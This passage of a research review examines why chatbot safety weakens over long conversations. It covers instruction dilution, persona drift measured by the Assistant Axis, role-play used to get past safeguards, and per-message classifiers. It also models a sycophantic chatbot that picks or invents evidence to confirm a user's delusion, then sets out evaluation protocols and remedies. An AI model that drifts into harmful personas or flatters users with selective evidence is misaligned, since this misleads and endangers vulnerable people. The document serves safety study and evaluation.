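| 1st | 100 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 20th | 3,900 | 2.5% | 34% | 3.7 |
| 200th | 39,900 | 0.25% | 4.8% | 6.0 |

The last column shows why dilution isn't inevitable: a score of 6 is enough to offset the conversation becoming 399 times longer. The calculation covers only one attention head, treats all the conversation's tokens as equally relevant and ignores later messages that repeat the instruction. In a real model, a question about suicide might raise the scores of the tokens that explain how to answer it.

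In practice, chatbots do follow their instructions less as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French" (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024). Within eight exchanges, Llama 2 was following its own instruction significantly less and had begun to follow the other copy's. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later research that found a similar decline in several kinds of model.

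It is less certain that dilution is the cause. When Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. Simple dilution would shrink that share with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it. They note that they showed only that attention and obedience decline together.

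*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts followed by identical text, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. In trained models, each tenfold increase in the length of that text shrank the difference to about 20% to 28% of its previous size. Raising the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution stopped the fading, at least in models early in training. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor measure of influence, because some tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute little information.

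Dilution could explain why Anthropic attaches reminders to users' messages, and why a model might give too little weight to a suicidal remark from hours earlier. It can't directly explain OpenAI's statement that safety *training* may degrade, because training isn't text in the context and so doesn't compete for attention. This distinction fits the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in which models strayed from the characters assigned by the system prompt but refused more unsafe questions.

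### Drift away from the assistant character

A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers train it to be one of them, a helpful and careful assistant, but it can still imitate the others. Persona drift is movement away from that trained character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

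As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester, and answer 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions. A judge model discarded the replies that did not fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations of the remaining replies to get one list of numbers per role, and did the same for the model speaking as itself.

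The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average across the roles, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations. A statistical method that looks for the main way the roles differ produced nearly the same direction, with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

To find where a reply falls on the axis, the researchers multiplied each of its average activations by the corresponding number in the axis and added the results. If the axis had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), a reply with average activations of (5, 10) would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A later reply with (5, 2) would score 4.6, which would mean that the model had moved away from the assistant end.

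Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They were especially likely to drift when users disclosed emotional pain, asked what it feels like to be an AI, or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the models within that range.

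This fits the experiment in which models played characters such as HAL 9000. Those models also returned toward their default behavior, and lost their characters faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed them about themselves.

The drift seems to depend mostly on the latest user message rather than build up over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen played a criminal and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. If so, a long conversation is risky when the user keeps sending messages that cause drift, and a change of subject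 can reverse it.

Drift is only a moderate predictor of harm. Across 2,750 opening exchanges that put a model in different roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful replies to a later request was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. A benevolent role such as an angel can be as far from the assistant as a malevolent one such as a demon. But Lu and colleagues also changed the activations directly and found evidence that position affects behavior. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a role to get around safeguards, and keeping them within the normal range (activation capping) prevented harmful replies in replays of several troubled conversations.

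Role-play may also explain some harmful replies in the replay tests by Moore and colleagues. In its written reasoning, one Qwen model often justified such replies by treating the conversation as fiction or metaphor. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive within the story. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a reply, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions provide.

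### A loop between a sycophantic chatbot and its user

The explanations so far concern the model, but the user also changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a conversation to test whether sycophancy could mislead an ideal Bayesian, a person who reasons perfectly and updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

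Suppose a man wonders whether he has made a mathematical breakthrough. He hasn't, but he starts out thinking the chances are even. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The man states an opinion. If he is 70% sure of the breakthrough, there is a 70% chance that he speaks in favor of it.
2. The chatbot privately obtains two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
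3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion he has just stated.
4. The man updates his belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A favorable report is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if the breakthrough is real as if it isn't, so it multiplies his odds by 1.5. An unfavorable report divides them by 1.5. One favorable report takes him from 50% to 60%, and three take him to 77%. Once he has heard 12 more favorable reports than unfavorable ones, his odds are about 130 to 1, and he is more than 99% sure that the breakthrough is real, although it isn't.

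The loop arises because his opinion influences what he hears next. The table, calculated from these rules, gives the chance that the next report favors the breakthrough. Both sycophantic chatbots are sycophantic in every round, but one can report only true evidence.

| The man's belief in the breakthrough | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic, true evidence only | Sycophantic, can invent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
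| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 98% | 40% | 63% | 98% |

The impartial chatbot gives him more evidence against the breakthrough than for it, whatever he believes, so he usually learns the truth. The truthful sycophant does the same at first. But once he is more than about 71% sure the breakthrough is real, most of the sycophant's reports support it, and each supportive report makes another more likely. The sycophant does this without lying, by choosing which of two facts to mention.

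Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations with one that always invented support. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds caused significantly more delusions than an impartial one. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the delusions but did not eliminate them.

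The researchers also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. These users were much safer, but still at some risk. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they were most at risk if it was sycophantic only some of the time, because constant flattery was easy to detect. A chatbot that chose which true facts to present misled them more often than one that made things up.

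In this model, the chatbot follows the same rule from the first round to the last, but its replies still get worse. With the truthful sycophant, the share of replies that support the false belief rises from 40% to 63% because the user has become more certain. A researcher who graded only the replies would record a decline and might wrongly conclude that the history had damaged the chatbot's training.

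The model shows that such a loop is possible, but no people took part. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, whereas a real person may have relatives who object or a mathematician to ask. Mehta and colleagues found two-way influence in real chat histories, which is consistent with the loop but doesn't establish it. In simulated conversations with open models, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that 73% to 81% of the replies that validated a delusional user's feelings also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was distressed but not delusional.

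### Classifiers that see one message at a time

Even if the model's safety training does not weaken, a classifier that scores each message separately can miss a harmful pattern. For this reason, *AI Psychosis* (2026) recommends monitoring the whole course of a conversation.

Suppose one user in 1,000 is in danger, and a certain kind of ambiguous remark is 1.5 times as common among those users as among others. One such remark raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is far too little to justify an alert. Twenty such remarks would raise it to 77% if each were independent evidence. A classifier that scores each message separately would estimate 0.15% all twenty times. Real remarks are not independent, so the true figure would be lower than 77%, but the remarks together would still be stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

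The same final message can also be safe or dangerous depending on what came before. *DailySafe* (2026) tested this with 60 pairs of conversations about everyday risks, where each pair differed only in one earlier user message. In one pair, a driver gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 meters, then asks about a garage with a clearance of 2.10 meters. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the plan in 3.3% of trials when the history made it dangerous and 73.3% when the history made it safe. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17.2% and 85.0%. Current models can clearly use an earlier warning, at least in conversations like these, but a classifier that reads only the last message would have to score both versions the same.

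Giving a classifier more text doesn't necessarily make it better at recognizing safe cases. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trained two versions of a classifier for companion chatbots, one on full conversations and the other on examples built around the first unsafe reply. The full-conversation version wrongly flagged 45.9% of the safe cases, compared with 27.1% for the other. The researchers suggest that pinpointing the first unsafe reply helps a classifier distinguish it from the harmless messages before it.

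### Which explanations have the best evidence?

This ranking gives the most weight to experiments that changed the proposed cause and measured what happened.

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation of earlier replies | Planting errors in the history caused more errors | The controlled tests used arithmetic and multiple-choice questions |
| 2 | Persona drift | Changing the activations changed the rate of harmful replies | Three open models and short simulated conversations |
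| 3 | Fading instructions | Instructions lose influence in several models, and offsetting the dilution can stop it | Doesn't directly explain the weakening of safety training |
| 4 | Single-message classifiers | One earlier message can make the same request safe or dangerous | Little public data on how often commercial classifiers miss patterns |
| 5 | Loop between chatbot and user | A mathematical model, supported by correlations in chat histories | No experiment with people |
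| 6 | Short training examples | Training on longer conversations improved general quality | No comparable test of safety, and refusals held up over 100 harmless exchanges |

Persona drift and imitation rank close together at the top. The evidence for persona drift is more relevant because Lu and colleagues measured harmful replies, but imitation has support from real chat histories as well as experiments. Training on short examples ranks last only because nobody has tested it properly. It may also help explain some of the others, since a model trained to recover from its own bad replies might imitate them less.

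Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models or from theory. Outside researchers can't examine activations or attention in ChatGPT or Claude, and those products add system prompts, reminders, classifiers and memory that could weaken any of these effects or introduce new ones. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer when given the same delusional conversation that made GPT-4o worse. If models only imitated the history, all three would have become less safe, so some models must be able to treat a troubled history as a warning instead of an example.

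## How can the effect of conversation length be studied systematically?

An experiment has to vary the conversation history and hold everything else constant to show how a long history affects a model's replies. Researchers can do this with recorded conversations, but it is much harder with live users, who react to whatever the chatbot writes. Each of the five main designs controls some parts of the conversation but not others.

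| Design | What it holds fixed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay test | The history and the final message | How the user would have reacted to different replies |
| Scripted test | Every user message | The same, and later messages may no longer fit the conversation |
| Simulated user | The user's personality and aims | Whether real people would behave that way |
| Logs from consenting users | Nothing, unless the researchers also control the model | What caused a change |
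| Randomized trial | On average, everything except the assigned condition | Rare harms, or which part of a history changed a reply |

### What each design gives up

A replay test offers the tightest control because every model reads the same recorded conversation. However, the user's messages are fixed and can't respond to the new replies. If a chatbot gives a reply at message 100 that would have persuaded a man to keep taking his medication, he will still write at message 120 that he has stopped, because that is what he told the original chatbot. For this reason, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* limits its causal claims to the user messages already on record. A replay can show that the conversation history changes a chatbot's next reply, but not how a delusional spiral develops.

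Later user messages in a scripted test can also stop making sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a fixed "yes" or "that one", which becomes incoherent if the chatbot has asked a different question than the script writer expected. Script writers can make every message self-contained, but then the user never answers the chatbot's questions.

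Simulated users do answer the chatbot, but not always as people would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration, so AI agents looked more successful with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated shoppers were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

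Neither study involved people in distress, who are probably harder to imitate. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user kept chatting while it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital.

Logs record what people really write, but researchers can't identify a cause from logs alone. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined logs with a controlled test. For two weeks, 38 US college students each used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions, in one continuous conversation that averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then used each student's log as the conversation history in the controlled test.

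A randomized trial could vary length directly by randomly giving the model either the whole conversation or only the last 50 messages. The person would see the same chat window either way.

### A worked protocol

The protocol described here follows Jain and colleagues in replaying real chat histories. It tests whether a model handles the same message less safely after a longer history. If so, it also measures how much of the change comes from length, from what the user wrote, and from what the chatbot wrote.

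Researchers first collect one conversation from each consenting user and cut it at a point where the user is in distress or delusional. Every conversation needs at least 350 messages before the cut, so that the same histories appear at every length. In *DelusionEval*, short histories dropped out of the longer conditions, which made the lengths hard to compare. Requiring 350 messages means the results will apply only to people who have conversations that long.

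For each history, a clinician writes ten final messages in the user's style. Each one reveals a danger and makes sense on its own, because the model will also receive it with no history. Two harmless messages, such as a question about a recipe, test whether a long history makes the model overcautious. Every final message goes into a fresh copy of the conversation, so one reply can't influence another.

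The model receives each final message after 0, 50, 150 and 350 earlier messages, always the ones immediately before it. Going from 50 to 350 therefore adds older messages and leaves the recent ones unchanged. Each history comes in three versions.

| Version | User's earlier messages | Chatbot's earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real history | Original | Original |
| Safe replies | Original | Safe replies of the same length |
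| Neutral text | Unrelated everyday chat of the same length | Unrelated everyday chat of the same length |

With no history the three versions are identical, so there are ten conditions. Suppose the model fails on 30% of the final messages with no history. After 350 messages it fails on 31% with neutral text, 34% with safe replies and 41% with the real history. Length would then account for 1 percentage point of the increase, the user's messages for about 3 and the chatbot's own replies for about 7.

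Safe replies give the model good examples to follow, so the 7-point difference reflects replacing bad examples with good ones, rather than removing the bad ones. Substituting replies can also create mismatches, such as a user thanking the chatbot for agreeing when it has just disagreed. Reviewers should remove the worst of these.

An eleventh condition would put 300 neutral messages before the 50 most recent real ones. Comparing it with the 50 real messages alone would show whether length matters in a conversation that is already troubled.

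#### Why neutral text needs its own condition

Harmless text can change a model's behavior too. *Please Reach Out* (2026) tested how often eight models referred users to help after the users disclosed symptoms of mental illness. The researchers expected a neutral earlier exchange to make no significant difference, but it lowered referrals in six of the models.

Jain and colleagues tested personal advice, using situations in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint of this. Adding unrelated text of the same length as the student's own log raised the sycophancy rate by 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a neutral condition like this, researchers would attribute such increases to the user's messages.

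In other experiments, neutral text had no effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models harmful or safe documents of matched length and asked them to continue in the same way. After harmful financial documents, 54.3% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none after the safe ones.

The kind of neutral text also matters. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* used only the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to full length. On ordinary tasks such as coding and math, the short version raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the long version by 0.068, so reply length made almost no difference. But hundreds of repetitions of one word don't resemble a chat. Jain and colleagues joined ordinary conversations from a public dataset, which is a better approach for safety tests.

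#### Running and grading the test

The software should run the conditions in random order over the same days, on one dated version of the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behavior under study and can even make the comparison less precise.

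Graders should see the final message and the reply but not the earlier conversation, since knowing that a reply came after 350 messages could influence their verdict. Hiding the condition completely is difficult. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, removed the prompts that distinguished their three conditions. A program given only the remaining chatbot text still identified the condition 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Researchers can ask graders to guess the condition and report how often the graders are right.

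Graders can't recognize some failures, such as a reply that uses a private code word for suicide, without reading the earlier conversation. A second group of graders should therefore read a sample of replies with the full conversation.

Two checks can show whether the whole procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which have a known difference. To apply the same checks to conversation length, researchers could split the replies without history into two random halves and confirm that the analysis finds no difference. They could then mix in a known number of unsafe replies and confirm that the analysis detects them.

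### Three outcomes to measure

Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring safety at different conversation depths, the time to the first unsafe reply, and recovery. The replay test measures the first as the rate of safe responses after 0, 50, 150 and 350 messages. The other two require the conversation to continue, so in a second stage a simulated user carries on from the end of each history and sends sensitive messages at fixed intervals.

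#### Time to first failure

Researchers can analyze time to first failure with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The hazard, h(i), is the chance that the *i*th sensitive message gets an unsafe reply, given that all the earlier ones got safe replies. The chance of getting through *t* sensitive messages without a failure is:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − h(i)), for i = 1 to t

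∏ means the product of the terms that follow it. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this formula to study how long nine models kept to a correct answer under pressure from the user. The table shows the formula applied to 200 invented conversations.

| Sensitive message | Conversations still going without a failure | First failures | Hazard h(i) | Survival S(t) | Ended early without a failure |
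|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 4 | 2% | 98.0% | 16 |
| 2nd | 180 | 9 | 5% | 93.1% | 21 |
| 3rd | 150 | 12 | 8% | 85.7% | 18 |
| 4th | 120 | 12 | 10% | 77.1% | 8 |
| 5th | 100 | 12 | 12% | 67.8% | – |

Of the 200 conversations, 49 (24.5%) contain a failure, but 63 others ended before the fifth message and had less opportunity to fail. The survival estimate, which accounts for this, is a 32% chance of a failure within five messages.

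The evidence of decline in this table is the hazard, which climbs from 2% to 12%. A falling survival curve doesn't show that a chatbot is getting worse, because S(t) never rises.

The hazard can mislead in the other direction, making a chatbot seem to improve when no conversation has become safer. Suppose half the conversations have a constant 20% hazard and the other half a constant 2%. The average starts at 11%, but the high-risk conversations soon fail and drop out, so by the 11th message it is about 4%. This kind of selection may explain why Li and colleagues found that a large total change of topic was associated with a lower risk of failure, which they interpret as adaptation.

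The definition of failure also affects the curve. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, counted a reply as a failure if it scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, then repeated the analysis with other cutoffs. A single number is useful for comparing models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the area under the survival curve, which is the average time before the event, up to a fixed limit. In the table, the first failure comes at message 4.5 on average if conversations without one count as 5.

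#### Recovery after a failure

Recovery is the share of safe replies to the next sensitive messages after an unsafe reply. It matters because a model that gives one bad answer and then corrects itself is much less dangerous than one that continues in the same direction. To compare models, researchers can put the same unsafe reply into every model's history and grade the next three replies. Using each model's own failures instead would be unfair to careful models, which may fail only in the hardest conversations.

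### How many replies, histories and users?

The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% that Moore and colleagues found in GPT-5.4's failures to discourage self-harm is a reasonable basis for planning. If every reply is independent, the number needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.452 ÷ 0.0123, or about 290 replies per condition. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this kind of calculation and can simulate cases in which the results are not independent.

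Replies to the same history are not independent, because some histories are harder than others. If a condition has *m* replies per history and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each history yields ten replies and the correlation between replies from the same history is 0.3, the experiment needs 3.7 times as many replies as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 1,070 replies per condition, from 107 histories. Miller found that the standard error on one widely used reading test tripled when he accounted for related questions.

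The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and a pilot study should check it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 for 36 programming tasks run 13 times each. These imply correlations from about 0.12 to 0.95. At 0.95, the protocol would need about 275 histories.

#### What pairing saves

The figure of 107 histories per condition assumes that each condition uses different histories, for a total of 214. The protocol instead uses the same histories in every condition and analyzes how the result for each history changes between conditions. If a history is hard at every length, its difficulty largely cancels out.

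Pairing reduces the number of histories needed more when a history's failure rate with no earlier messages correlates strongly with its rate with 350. With a correlation of 0.5, 64 histories would be enough for both conditions together, and with a correlation of 0.8, 38 would be enough. If some histories make the model more careful and others make it less careful, the correlation will be low and pairing will reduce the number only a little.

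#### Why the number of users matters most

Generating more replies from the same histories soon stops helping. The table shows what the unpaired version requires in each condition, again with a correlation of 0.3.

| Replies per history | Histories needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 288 |
| 10 | 107 | 1,070 |
| 100 | 89 | 8,900 |
| Unlimited | 87 | Unlimited |

Several histories from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because they share that person's beliefs and way of writing. Suppose the 107 histories came from only six users, the number who supplied the self-harm conversations in *DelusionEval*. If replies to different histories from the same user had a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,070 replies would provide about as much information as 52 independent ones. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points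 or more.

The analysis should follow the same logic. Moore and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling participants first and then conversations within each participant. They also repeated their main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different participant each time.

### What can distort the results

#### Conversations that end early

Survival analysis assumes that conversations which ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the others, which may be false. If users leave when a chatbot disagrees with them, its longest conversations will be with the people it agreed with. In the table of 200 conversations, 63 ended early. The share with a failure by the fifth message would be 24.5% if none of those 63 would have failed by then, and 56% if all of them would have. Researchers should report this range alongside the estimate.

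The chatbot can also end the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on the last day of the script that Sterna and colleagues used, and they recorded no rating for that day. Ending a chat could protect the user or leave them without help, so researchers should decide beforehand how to count it.

Excluding failed runs creates a similar problem. Jain and colleagues had to leave out 38% of the student histories for Llama 4 Scout because the model produced nonsense after reading them.

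#### Silent updates and missing memory

If researchers test short histories one week and long ones the next, an unannounced model update in between will look like an effect of length. Mixing short and long tests within the same period prevents this. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts every day helps show when an update happened.

The memory feature, which API tests usually leave out, may matter more than the conversation. Jain and colleagues used a model to condense each student's log into a profile, then gave models the profile instead of the log.

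| Model | Change in sycophancy with the full log | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain much of the increase. Commercial memory systems work differently, and researchers can test them only through the app, using accounts with a built-up history.

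#### Judge models affected by what they read

Researchers can measure how much a long history changes a judge model's grades by attaching the same 100 replies to short and long histories. Any change in the grades must then come from the judge.

A judge can still be biased when the conversation history is hidden from it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that answer length influences even stronger judges. If a chatbot's replies grow longer as a conversation continues, this bias could hide a decline in safety or create a false one. Replacing the judge partway through a study can also shift the scores, even if the replies haven't changed.

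Detailed grading instructions may not help enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. A judge could pass a supportive-sounding reply even when the instructions explain why it is dangerous for that user. Clinicians need to grade a random sample from every condition, because a judge that is accurate on short histories may not be accurate on long ones.

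### Privacy, consent and access to data

Long chat histories are among the most private records a person can share. They may contain medical details, sexual messages and the secrets of relatives who never agreed to take part in the study. A replay test also sends the history to the developer of every model tested, so the consent form has to cover that.

Moore and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board. They used software to replace names and other identifying details in windows of up to 20 messages, and eight researchers then checked these by hand. They released the windows under a data use agreement. They judged that they could not reliably anonymize longer histories and kept those private, so outsiders can't check the results on length.

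Anonymization can also affect the test. The software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats, which could signal to a model that it is being tested.

Participants need control over what they share, although this makes the data less complete. Jain and colleagues let students delete any exchange, and 6 of the 38 removed a total of 14 queries. Someone in crisis might delete the messages that matter most. Researchers who follow participants in real time also need a clinician on call and a rule for when they will break confidentiality, which they should explain to participants in advance.

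Replay tests and simulated users put no vulnerable person at risk, because nobody in distress reads the replies. A trial with real users carries that risk, even if it only compares the ordinary product with a safer version, so researchers need a rule for stopping early if either group does worse.

Finding enough users is the hardest part. The protocol needs between 38 and 107 people with very long, troubled conversations, but the Stanford project behind *DelusionEval* had 19. AI companies have far more such histories, with the date and model version attached. A company could run the protocol on its own servers and publish the failure rate at each conversation length without releasing any chats. Outside researchers could write the analysis plan beforehand and audit the grading.

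### Sampling months of use

A single long conversation history can't represent someone who opens a new chat every day for eight months. Recording everything that person writes would be intrusive and expensive, so researchers have to sample their chats.

Researchers could record people's chatbot conversations for one randomly chosen week each month, then ask them the same short questions about sleep, social contact and reliance on the chatbot at the end of that week. Random selection matters because people who pick their own excerpts are likely to share the most dramatic ones. Graders could read every conversation of more than 350 messages and one in 20 of the rest, counting each of the shorter ones 20 times to restore the right proportions.

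Researchers can use saved copies of an account to separate the effect of accumulated memory from that of a new model. For example, they could save a user's memory notes in September and again in March, then send the same test messages to the old and new models with each set of notes. Comparing safe-response rates between the two sets of notes on the same model would show the effect of memory, and comparing the two models with the same notes would show the effect of the new model.

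| | September notes | March notes |
|---|---|---|
| September model | 92% | 84% |
| March model | 95% | 87% |

She would have experienced a drop from 92% to 87%. The table shows that six months of accumulated notes lowered safety by 8 points and that the new model recovered 3 of them. This comparison is possible only if the September model is still available in March. The monthly questions are also necessary because the comparison does not measure how the woman herself has changed.

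### Quick tests and slow field studies

A replay test can be finished before a company releases a model. Moore and colleagues estimate that all their runs on 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting cost about $3,500 in API fees. A field study that follows people for six months is much slower and far more expensive, but only a field study can show whether unsafe replies change what people believe or do.

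Jain and colleagues suggest having people judge replies to test prompts inside their own chat windows. This keeps the real conversation history and user, and each test takes minutes. The method suits questions about advice or politics better than messages about suicide, which researchers shouldn't insert into a vulnerable person's chat.

Quick tests are useful for predicting harm only if their results match what happens in the field. Researchers could check this by ranking several models by their replay scores and again by the outcomes of people who used them for months. The two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six with three models, but only one time in 120 with five. A test that passed this check could screen new releases, with a new field study every year or two to make sure it still predicts what happens to users.

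## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Remedies for unsafe replies in long conversations either change how the model responds or limit how people use it. Researchers have tested changes to the model, mostly with simulated users. Lawmakers have focused more on limiting use, though there is much less evidence on whether that works.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to prevent failures that span separate conversations. These notes record signs of suicide, self-harm or violence toward others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. If a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, a note about it could lead ChatGPT to refuse on Thursday to look up when the colleague's office closes. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but does not say how many days. Mental health experts advised the company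 on when to write a note and how long to take it into account.

In the same update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's training so it would better recognize warning signs that build up within one conversation. The company reported these improvements in safe responses. The last column is calculated from the company's figures.

| Test | Improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% |
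| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 72% |
| Harm to others, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 66% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates or conversation lengths. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, so a rate that grew by half must have started at two-thirds or lower. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the rate started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT failed to respond safely in at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the update. The tests were deliberately difficult, so this failure rate doesn't represent ordinary use.

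The gains within one conversation probably came more from the new training than from the notes, which are mainly meant to carry information between conversations. OpenAI did later test GPT-6 Astra with and without a safeguard of this kind, and found significant gains.

Stored notes about suicide or violence are sensitive, and some will be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly recorded a threat could lead ChatGPT to treat harmless questions as suspicious for as long as OpenAI kept the note. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make ordinary replies worse, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT writes a note about someone who poses no threat and is not at risk.

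Some business customers don't let OpenAI retain their data. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the safety systems available to these customers evaluate each interaction separately. OpenAI is developing a system that would find patterns across interactions, which could reveal warning signs over time, without giving its staff access to the content. The content would stay on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls.

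### Telling the model about the user's state

A simpler remedy is to tell the model, before each reply, how delusional the user's latest message appears to be. *AI Psychosis* tested this with simulated users based on real people's Reddit posts. One group of these people had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. A comparison group had posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each conversation had 34 turns, apparently 17 messages from each side.

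A small program scored each user message from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts from the communities about paranoia and similar experiences. As a remedy, the researchers added this score to the model's prompt and told the model to respond "accordingly". The table shows the average change in the score per turn.

| Model | Delusion-related users | Same users, with the model told the score | Comparison users |
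|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

Adding one sentence turned a rising score into a falling one. In a further test with Qwen-8B, the score still fell in 50-turn conversations, but not to normal levels. In the 34-turn conversations with Qwen-8B, the delusion-related users averaged 0.72 without the remedy and 0.54 with it, compared with 0.37 for the comparison users.

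The score is a crude measure of delusion. A comparison user's remark about someone's "fat paycheck" scored 0.45, the same as another user's vision of a café that felt destined for him. The experiment also had no condition in which the model received a random score. Without one, it's impossible to tell whether the model used the score or became more careful because every prompt contained the word "delusion".

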